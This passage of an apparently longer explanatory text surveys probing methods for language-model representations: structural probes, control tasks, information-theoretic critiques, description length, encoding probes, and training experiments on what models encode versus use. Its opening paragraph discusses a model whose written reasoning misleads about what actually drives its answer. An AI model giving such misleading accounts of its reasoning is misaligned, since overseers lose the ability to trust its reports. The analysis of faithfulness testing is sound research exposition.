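That narrower claim is right, but a misleading account can also pass the tests that support it. Suppose the model writes that the Hohokam were the mound builders, and then answers "Hohokam" because of that sentence. If replacing the sentence with dots changes the answer, the reasoning does affect the answer. But a reader would expect the model to answer "Hohokam" even without the professor's opinion, when it would actually answer "Mississippian".

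## Reading linguistic information from a model's representations

Planted clues can show whether an explanation identifies what drove an output, but not what a model's representations contain. Researchers mostly study the representations with probes, which are trained to predict a property from them. Probes are easy to train, but their accuracy is hard to interpret because a probe can score well even when the model has done nothing to compute the property.

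### Probing for grammatical number

To probe Pythia-70m for the subject's grammatical number at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher writes a few thousand phrases of this form with different nouns. The researcher saves the vector that one layer computes for each phrase's last token and labels it 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular.

Half of the singular subjects and half of the plural subjects should come with a singular second noun, and the rest with a plural one. If plural subjects usually came with a plural second noun, as in "The keys to the cabinets", the probe could score well just by detecting the number of the last noun.

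The probe is often a logistic regression, which computes

p(plural) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the saved vector. Training adjusts the 512 weights in w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels, while the language model stays unchanged. If w · h + b is 2.5 for a phrase, the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.92.

The researcher then tests the probe on phrases whose nouns were not in its training data. Otherwise, the probe could pass by memorising that phrases with "keys" have the label 1, which would show nothing about plurals in general.

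It also helps to train the same probe on the vectors from the model's lookup table, before the first layer. At that stage "cabinet" has the same vector whatever the subject is, so the probe can only guess and should get about 50% right. If accuracy is 95% a few layers later, attention must have brought the information over from the subject. A probe on "keys" itself could score well even before the first layer, because that word's vector in the lookup table may already encode that it is plural.

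The probe's weights roughly show where in the vector the information is. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, describe a method that ranks the numbers in the vector by the size of their weights and keeps only the top few. If a probe still does well with those few, they hold much of the information. The studies they review found linguistic information spread over many of these numbers, but unevenly.

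### Syntax trees in BERT

Unlike grammatical number, which needs only one label per phrase, a syntax tree connects all the words of a sentence. Most probing studies use dependency trees, in which every word except one attaches to another word. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", "keys" attaches to "rust" as its subject, "cabinet" attaches to "keys", and "to" attaches to "cabinet". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is 1 for "keys" and "rust", even though three words separate them, and 2 for the adjacent words "cabinet" and "rust".

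In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for these distances in a model's representations. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, set out how it works. The probe takes the difference between two words' vectors, multiplies it by a matrix B, and squares the length of the result:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

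Training adjusts B to match these values as closely as possible to the tree distances in human-annotated sentences. For a new sentence, researchers compute d for every pair of words and connect all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of true links that this set contains. The links have no direction or label, so the probe can connect "keys" with "rust" without showing that "keys" is the subject.

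Hewitt and Manning found that distances computed this way closely matched the trees, although BERT had been trained only to predict text. In the same year, Ian Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT's layers roughly follow the order of steps in older language software. Parts of speech were most accessible in earlier layers, syntactic structure in later ones, and information closer to meaning, such as which expressions refer to the same person, in layers after that.

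### Larger models, and sentences that defeat the probe

Later work has found syntax trees in larger models too. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained structural probes on every layer of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Before training, they subtracted each word's lookup vector from its later vectors, to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. The scores typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In T5 3B, most layers gave low scores, but the best one recovered more than 70% of the links. (A model's probe score did not predict how well it told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.)

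A probe's average score doesn't show which sentences it fails on. Diego-Simón and colleagues looked for such sentences using Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They trained two probes on 11,827 English sentences from the web: a structural probe and an extended version that also predicts the direction and type of each link between words. They then tested both on further web sentences and on 80,000 constructed ones, such as "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves".

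The probe was much less accurate when two linked words were farther apart. In simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The probe was also less accurate on links deep in the tree. At a depth of 10, it was no more accurate on the web sentences than the raw vectors without a trained matrix.

When a short phrase separated the subject from the verb, the probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to connect the verb with both "keys" and "cabinet". BERT-large, which uses the context on both sides of each word, did somewhat better.

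The probe did worse when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The key to the cabinet", than when they differed. Choosing a verb form, by contrast, is harder for a model when the nouns differ in number. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this difference helps the probe because only one of the nouns fits the verb.

The predictability of the words made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell that probes did not generalise to sentences of invented words. The two results may seem to conflict, but they could both be right, because a real word in an unlikely place is a milder test than an invented word.

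The failures do not show that the models lack the correct tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which may teach the probe to prefer short links. The models may also encode syntax in a form that multiplying by a single matrix cannot recover, or they may not encode the tree correctly. These explanations are hard to separate with the probe alone. There is some reason to suspect the probe, since the much smaller Pythia model that Yao and colleagues studied chose the right verb in most sentences of this kind.

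### Models of several languages

Probing studies now cover many languages, but unevenly. In *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025) list work on verbal aspect in Russian, agreement in French, and metaphor in Spanish, Russian and Persian. They found few studies that probe features only some languages have, such as lexical tone, and found that researchers generally neglect languages with little training text. Many recent studies probe one layer after another to find where a model encodes a property.

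A multilingual model might encode "plural" once for all languages or separately for each. To test this, a researcher could train a probe for grammatical number on English sentences and test it on Spanish ones. If the probe worked, the model would represent number at least partly the same way in both languages. Resck and colleagues report related evidence from a 2024 study of subject-verb agreement by Ferrando and Costa-jussà. The study found a direction common to English and Spanish that also affected the model's choice of verb.

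*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reports that components specific to one language seem to be concentrated in the early and late layers, with more shared processing in between. Most of this evidence comes from altering or tracing parts of models, not from probes.

In a 2025 conference review of the field, Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models encode grammar better than meaning and that monolingual models outperform multilingual ones. The first conclusion is based largely on comparing probing scores between tasks. Those tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, so a lower score for semantic roles than for parts of speech doesn't by itself show that a model encodes less about meaning.

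### Control tasks

Even a probe that predicts part of speech with nearly 100% accuracy may not show that the model represents grammatical categories. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word "cabinet" from its vector can learn to answer "noun". Its success would then show only that the vector identifies the word, which is expected.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label and kept that label for every occurrence of the word. "Cabinet" might count as a verb throughout, for instance, and "keys" as an adverb. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, a probe can only learn them word by word. They then defined

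selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic property − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both identify 97% of parts of speech correctly, but one gets 92% on the control task and the other gets 72%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two accuracies, are 5 and 25 points. The first probe memorises so well that its 97% accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. The second probe's result is harder to explain by memorisation.

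Simple probes tend to be more selective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a selectivity of 40.81 points for logistic regression and 24.43 for a small neural network. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a forerunner of BERT, were not selective.

Selectivity can also change conclusions about layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. The better layer for parts of speech therefore depends on the measure, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that properties follow a fixed order across layers.

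Control tasks assume that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* tested this by replacing the trained language model with one that had random parameters, and accuracy on the control task fell substantially. The trained model's representations must therefore have helped with the random labels too, presumably because some representations make it easier to tell words apart. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object that selectivity penalises memorising, even though anyone who learns a language has to memorise its words.

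### The sentence already contains the information

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic difficulty. People often describe probing as measuring how much information a representation holds about a property. Information theory has a standard definition of this quantity, mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T before seeing the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after seeing it. The mutual information between T and R is the difference between the two. If T is whether the subject is singular or plural, and both are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit. If R fully determines T, H(T | R) is 0 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

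Let S be the sentence. The model computes R from S, and no computation can add information about T that S did not contain, so I(T; R) cannot be greater than I(T; S). If the model gives every sentence different vectors, someone with unlimited resources could recover the sentence from its vectors, so I(T; S) cannot be greater than I(T; R) either. In that case, the two are equal.

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, a model's representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. Similarly, an encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, although nobody can read it without the key. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because, ignoring the limited precision of numbers in a computer, there are far more possible vectors than sentences. The argument applies to any layer that meets the assumption, even in an untrained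 network.

They concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the mutual information. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds linguistic structure in the representation.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction. They split the probe's average loss, which is low when it gives the right labels high probabilities, into three terms:

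loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best ones derivable from the representation. A low loss can come from an informative representation, which makes I(T; R) large, or from a probe that has learned the task well, which makes KL small.

This formula and the result of Pimentel and colleagues also help interpret differences in probing loss between layers. If H(T) and I(T; R) are the same at every layer, these differences can come only from KL. A better score at layer 8 than at layer 2 then means that this probe, with this amount of training data, came closer to extracting information present at both layers.

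### How much BERT adds to the words

Pimentel and colleagues still thought that probes needed something to be compared with. Instead of random labels, they used vectors that depend only on the word and ignore the rest of the sentence. One set gave each word an arbitrary vector of its own, which the probe could adjust in training. The other came from fastText, a program that assigns similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. These are their estimates for English, with a multilingual version of BERT:

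| Property | Uncertainty at the start | Left after arbitrary word vectors | Left after fastText | Left after BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 bits | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Type of dependency link | 4.48 bits | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

For parts of speech, fastText removes 89% of the uncertainty and BERT removes 94%, so a probe's high accuracy on this task is weak evidence of what BERT does with a sentence. The type of grammatical link between words depends more on context, since "keys" can be a subject in one sentence and an object in another. On this task BERT's advantage over fastText is larger, at 12% of the initial uncertainty. That advantage was largest in English among the 11 languages studied.

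In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, because they also identify the word. Yet the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT than for fastText in six of the 11 languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. This happened because the probes had limited training data and could not extract everything from BERT's vectors. The estimates were meant to measure the amount of information, but they partly measured how easy it was to extract.

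Zhu and Rudzicz argue that this kind of comparison and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are nearly equivalent, and they derive very similar errors for the two methods. Their data do not support their further claim that the methods "highly agree" in practice. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the correlation between the two methods was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They compare these figures with correlations between accuracy and loss, which they call strong baselines, but none of those is above 0.18.

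### Description length

Pimentel and colleagues ended by asking for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. In the same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a measure close to it, called description length. It is the fewest bits one person needs to send the labels to another when both already have the representations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is almost no bits when p is close to 1, and 1 bit when the probe splits the probability evenly between two labels.

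In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

description length = n₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(label | representation, earlier blocks)

Here n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over all the later labels. The following figures are invented, for 1,000 singular and plural subjects at two layers:

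| Labels sent | Labels already available for training | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 290 bits | 430 bits |

A probe trained on 400 labels does equally well at both layers, but the description length is shorter at layer A because the probe needed far fewer examples there. Random labels for words would take many bits to send, since the probe has to learn each word's label separately. The method therefore penalises memorising without needing a separate control task.

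Saying that a model "encodes" grammatical number can only mean that a specified kind of probe, trained on a specified amount of data, recovers number easily from the model's representations, and does so better than from a suitable baseline, such as the word alone. The mere presence of the information is too weak a standard, because any representation that preserves the sentence would meet it. Ease of extraction is also more relevant to how the model works, because its later layers can extract information only in limited ways. Other experiments are needed to test whether those layers use or need the information.

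### Predicting the representation from the properties

Ordinary probes cannot show which of two properties matters more to a representation. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give an example from wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. A probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer, and another probe identified the speech sound with 70.3% accuracy at a different layer. (Both figures average the accuracy over the labels, so that rare ones count as much as common ones.)

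We can't conclude that the model represents speakers more strongly than sounds, because the two tasks have different sets of labels and different levels of difficulty. Correcting for chance would not solve the problem. If a model recorded a yes-or-no property in just one of the 768 numbers in a vector, a probe that found this number would be 100% accurate, even if the other 767 had nothing to do with the property.

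Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that starts from known properties of the text or speech and predicts the model's vectors. They measure its error as unexplained variance:

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted vectors, and SS_tot is the sum of the squared differences between the actual vectors and their average. UV is 0 if the properties predict the vectors perfectly, and 1 if they do no better than the average vector. To find what one property adds, the researchers leave it out and fit the regression again:

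contribution = UV(all properties except this one) − UV(all properties)

If two properties overlap, leaving out one makes little difference, because the other still supplies the information they share. A property's contribution includes only what it adds to the others.

In the original wav2vec2 model, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to predicting the vectors, the opposite of what one might expect from the 94.5% and 70.3%. The difference between the two kinds of probe was even clearer in a copy of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the copy's top layers better than by always guessing the most common sound, but speech sounds contributed almost nothing to predicting the vectors.

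For BERT, Shen and colleagues compared syntactic properties with the words themselves, represented by 100-dimensional fastText vectors. Leaving out either increased the unexplained variance, but leaving out the words increased it more. The syntactic properties therefore explained some variance that the word vectors did not. Results were similar for two related models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. This is evidence against the view that syntactic probes succeed only because they identify words.

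A fastText vector only approximates a word's identity, so any part of that identity it misses could be credited to syntax. The set of syntactic properties also includes the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, along with parts of speech, link types and tree depth. BERT receives each token's position as part of its input, so some of the apparent contribution of syntax may come from position. Shen and colleagues removed the whole set at once, so their results do not rule this out.

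The contributions of different properties are also harder to compare than they look, because a property described by more numbers can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues compressed the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25 in a test on wav2vec2, the words' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. They consider it more reliable to compare the same property across models than to compare different properties.

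### Semantic properties and shuffled labels

Researchers also use probes to look for facts about meaning. Psychologists have collected lists of the properties people associate with words, for example that a dog barks and has four legs. If a regression can predict these properties from a word's vector, researchers often conclude that the model has learned them. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) tested this conclusion with BERT's vectors and three such sets of lists.

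They compared the real properties with shuffled ones, which kept only the range of values and the proportion of empty entries. They also estimated the method's best possible score by predicting each set of properties from itself. The score for McRae and Buchanan, which list separate properties, depends on the ten properties that the regression ranks highest. The score for Binder, which contains ratings, is a correlation.

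| Collection | Real properties | Best possible | Shuffled properties | Best possible, shuffled | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

In Abdelhalim and colleagues' table, the real properties scored about two and a half to three times as high as the shuffled ones in every collection, so the vectors contain information that connects words with their actual properties. This contradicts their statement that the shuffled properties reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones.

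In the table, shuffled properties scored well above random noise, so a score above zero is not evidence that a model has learned anything about meaning. Raw scores are also hard to judge without knowing the highest score the method could reach, which was 0.27, so even a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum.

In another test, they replaced the categories in the McRae collection, such as "animal" for a dog, with random ones. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, which they take as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning. But they left all the other properties unchanged, so if categories make up a small share of the list, the score could not have fallen far. They also report high correlations when the regression had to predict differences in word length, which they call meaningless. But a vector may well encode word length, even though it has nothing to do with meaning.

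Their more persuasive objection is that a regression may predict "has fur" for "otter" because the vector for "otter" is close to the vector for "beaver", even if no part of the "otter" vector represents fur. The same problem arises with parts of speech and word identity. The advantage of real properties shows that similar vectors tend to belong to words with similar properties, but not that BERT encodes each property separately.

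All of these vectors came from BERT's lookup table, so the results are weak evidence about probes on later layers. In a separate study of attention, Abdelhalim and colleagues did examine later layers, and found that by the middle of the model a token's vector was very different from its original one. They treat this as a problem for methods that assume each vector still represents its own word. But a probe for the subject's number at "cabinet" depends on that word's vector containing information from other words.

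## Training experiments on what is encoded and what is needed

A probe might recover the grammatical number of a sentence's subject from a model whose task doesn't require it. Researchers can test whether this happens by controlling the training data so that they know which properties the task requires.

### Data in which tense cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained natural language inference models on parts of MNLI in which one property never varied. For tense, they kept only the pairs in which both the premise and the hypothesis had a main verb in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model decide whether one sentence implied the other. This left 69,652 pairs, about 18% of the training set. They made similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

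For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on equally large samples of ordinary MNLI, where the property varies and could be useful. They then trained probes on the sentence vectors from each model, using separate sentences in which the property varied. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model and training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors, ordinary data | 82.4% | 76.6% | 75.5% |
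| Sum of word vectors, property constant | 82.2% | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| LSTM (average of states), ordinary data | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| LSTM (average of states), property constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| LSTM (last state), ordinary data | 80.4% | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| LSTM (last state), property constant | 78.4% | 78.9% | 72.8% |

The probes recovered each property about equally well whether or not it had been useful in the model's training. The largest difference for any model was 2.6 percentage points. The probes can't have done this by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in their test sentences did not carry it in their training sentences.

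Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the LSTM that averages its states. Even then, constant tense made little difference. In a comparison on smaller samples, the probe's accuracy was 63.1% with constant tense and 63.8% with ordinary data.

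This design has two weaknesses. Nobody knows how much tense helps on ordinary MNLI, so the two kinds of training may differ less than they seem. Also, training a model only on past-tense sentences removes the incentive to encode tense but doesn't push the model to discard it.

An artificial task avoids both problems. The premise and the hypothesis are strings of letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so the "c" had nothing to do with the answer. A probe still detected it well above chance in an LSTM's vectors. When they made the LSTM smaller, it did the task equally well but the probe became less accurate, which suggests that a model with spare capacity keeps information it doesn't need.

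### Equal accuracy and unequal variance

A model may also represent a feature only weakly even when it needs that feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks had a separate output for each feature and learned to compute both perfectly on new lists.

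In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the network's last internal layer each feature explained, using a regression like Shen and colleagues' encoding probe. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard feature explained around 5%.

A small example shows why such a gap need not affect the outputs. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total. But the next layer can recover both features perfectly from the signs. If we tripled the second number and divided the next layer's weights on it by three, the two shares would be equal and every output would stay the same. The share of variance therefore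 depends partly on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the outputs.

An ordinary probe would find both features in the trained network, because the network's own final step is linear and reads both correctly. Methods that look for the largest patterns first can miss the hard one. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but they had to keep at least four for its accuracy on the hard one to rise above chance. They expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because training rewards reproducing as much of the variance as possible.

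They traced the gap to two main causes:

- **Learning order.** The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- **Several ways to compute the hard feature.** Take the simpler case of checking whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. A network can check for "X or Y, but not both", or for "X without Y, or Y without X". These routes produce different intermediate patterns, and a regression on the final answer misses much of them.

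To account for the second cause, they repeated the regression with every possible combination of the hard feature's inputs. This change alone left a large gap. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature was slightly ahead.

The variance a feature explained also depended on factors unrelated to its difficulty. Features that were rare in the training data explained less variance than common ones, even when the network computed both perfectly. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. A researcher who ranked properties by variance would therefore put grammatical number near the bottom. Lampinen and colleagues think the difference arises because there are many possible nouns but only two grammatical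 numbers.

Not all networks favour easy features. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour first. Small networks trained with a common optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues also altered the representations, which confirmed that the network used the faint signal for the hard feature. Their 2025 paper gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a system using information that is hard to read. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, so every step depends on information that a simple probe could not recover. It is too slow for many practical purposes, and nothing suggests that language models work this way, but it shows that a system need not store the information it uses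 in a readable form.

The information a model encodes can differ from the information it needs. Ravichander and colleagues' probes easily read information that the task did not require, while Lampinen and colleagues' networks relied on a feature that barely showed up in their representations.

### Making a shortcut less influential and easier to read

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that training a model not to rely on a shortcut in most cases made the shortcut easier to extract from its representations. They fine-tuned BERT with several methods designed to discourage shortcuts such as word overlap. In these methods, a weaker model learns the shortcut, and its predictions change how the main model trains.

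One method, debiased focal loss, changes how much each training example counts:

loss = −(1 − p_weak)^γ · log p_main

Here p_weak and p_main are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose γ = 2 and the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 whenever the words overlap. If entailment is correct, the example's weight is 0.1² = 0.01. If the correct label is "not entailment", which the weak model gives a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.9² = 0.81. A pair like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" then counts 81 times as much as a pair where the shortcut works.

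Mendelson and Belinkov trained a probe to tell whether all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. They measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the description length with one. A higher figure means that overlap is easier to read. These are some of the results for models trained on MNLI:

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on HANS pairs where overlap misleads |
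|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random parameters | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| BERT with ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Focal loss, weak model given overlap features | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Focal loss, weak model a very small BERT | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract from the model, and training against the shortcut made it easier still. Raising γ also made overlap easier to extract. The change was fairly specific to the shortcut, since compression for other linguistic properties, such as tense and subject number, hardly differed between the debiased models and the ordinary one.

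Mendelson and Belinkov do not establish why this happens, but it is easy to see how both results can be true. Suppose the vector for a pair of sentences is

h = o·v + c·u

where o records whether the words overlap, c records whether the meaning of the first sentence implies the second, and v and u are two perpendicular directions. The model's score for "entailment" is w · h = o(w · v) + c(w · u). If training makes w · v equal to zero, overlap has no effect on the score, however large v is. A probe has its own weights and can still read o from the same vector.

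Alternatively, the model may still use overlap, but differently. Since the new loss puts most weight on misleading pairs, the model could benefit from detecting overlap and then relying more on word order. It would then no longer treat overlap as evidence for "entailment", but it would need to detect overlap more reliably than before. The probe results fit both explanations.

The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, another inference dataset, two methods improved accuracy on HANS while making overlap slightly harder to extract. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, models that resisted the shortcut better also tended to encode it more accessibly, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, negative words in MNLI, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the individual figures are rough.

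### Predicting what fine-tuning will pick up

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that probes can still help predict a model's behaviour if researchers probe the model before fine-tuning and compare two features instead of looking at one.

They studied tasks in which a model can learn the right rule (the target) or a shortcut. Suppose the task is to recognise grammatical sentences:

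| Sentence | Verb agrees with subject (target) | Noun before the verb is singular (shortcut) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet are old | yes | yes | grammatical |
| The key to the cabinets are old | no | no | ungrammatical |
| The keys to the cabinet is old | no | yes | ungrammatical |

If the training data contains only sentences like the first two, both rules fit perfectly. Sentences like the third are evidence against the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues varied their share of the training data from 0% to 50% and recorded the smallest share at which the fine-tuned model did the task almost perfectly. They compared this with

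relative extractability = description length of shortcut / description length of target

The ratio is above 1 when the target is easier to extract than the shortcut.

They began with a small LSTM that classified sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a "2" as the shortcut. When the target was the presence of a "1", the ratio was about 1.3, and the LSTM learned the right rule even though only 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the LSTM kept making mistakes even with many counterexamples.

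For pretrained models, they built 20 pairs of targets and shortcuts from three areas of English grammar. Across these pairs, models tended to need less evidence when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In most cases, the ratio predicted the result better than the extractability of either feature alone. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models often learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

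This helps explain BERT's failure on HANS. The 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule make up only 0.07% of the training data, less than the smallest non-zero share that Lovering and colleagues tested. McCoy and colleagues later largely fixed the problem by adding more pairs to the training data. If half of these contradicted the rule, as in HANS itself, they raised the share to about 3.6%. BERT could therefore encode who saw whom and still learn to count shared words, because overlap was easier to extract and few training examples contradicted the overlap rule.

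The correlations are less surprising than they look because Lovering and colleagues let the whole language model adjust when they measured description length, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged. For the grammar tasks, they measured the target by training the model to separate sentences like the first in the table from sentences like the third, which is the same distinction the fine-tuned model has to learn. The measurement therefore partly repeats the fine-tuning it is used to predict, and probes on a frozen model might predict less well.

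Lovering and colleagues also say that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a model on parsing, to make syntax easier to extract, and then fine-tuning it on the task.

### Later tests

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs instead of from labelled examples. GPT-2 continued film reviews, earning a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature and for negative text otherwise.

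In one task, the target was the word "film" and the shortcut was an opening "A". In training without counterexamples, prompts began with "A film review:" or "Movie review:", so either feature would do. The counterexamples began with "A movie review:". As in the earlier study, the harder the target was to extract, the more counterexamples GPT-2 needed:

| Target | Relative extractability of the target | Share of counterexamples needed for high reward on them |
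|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A rating of at least 6 out of 10 | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces | 0.19 | 50% |

In three other tasks, the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, and GPT-2's reward on these prompts was high regardless of the share.

More counterexamples often did not help on prompts that had the target without the shortcut, a combination that never occurred in training. GPT-2 had therefore learned when to ignore the shortcut without fully learning the right rule. On the spaces task with many counterexamples, it seems to have written negative reviews whether or not the prompt contained the target. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which training had failed and tested only one pair of features at a time, so the results may not describe a large model trained on many kinds of request.

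Lampinen and colleagues' 2024 study includes a test that partly answers the objection about adjusting the whole model. They trained new classifiers on their networks' representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied much more on the easy feature when both were highly predictive, but about equally on each when both were weak predictors. So a difference in how strongly a network represents two features can affect classifiers built on it, even if the network computes both features perfectly.

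Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, studied theoretically when fine-tuning makes stored information usable. They analysed a simplified transformer that learns facts in pretraining and is then fine-tuned to answer questions. They proved that, under certain conditions, the model can answer questions about facts that never appear in fine-tuning. One condition is that the fine-tuning data cover enough of the ways in which pretraining expressed that kind of fact. A model may therefore store a fact that it cannot yet use, and limited further training may be enough to make that fact usable.

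### Present use and future learning

These findings are compatible because they concern models at different stages of training. Lovering and colleagues measured a pretrained model to predict what it would rely on after fine-tuning. Ravichander and colleagues, and Mendelson and Belinkov, measured models already trained on their task. By then the weights applied to the representation are fixed, and a probe gives no information about them because it learns its own.

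A lender choosing a model to fine-tune on loan applications therefore benefits from knowing that applicants' sex is easier to extract than their repayment history. If the two are correlated in the training data, the fine-tuned model is likely to base its predictions on sex.

Together, the studies also suggest a risk that Mendelson and Belinkov did not test. If training against word overlap makes overlap easier to extract while hardly changing other linguistic properties, the debiased model might adopt the overlap rule more readily than an ordinary model when fine-tuned on new data. Its good score on HANS would not reveal this risk.

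### From small networks to large models

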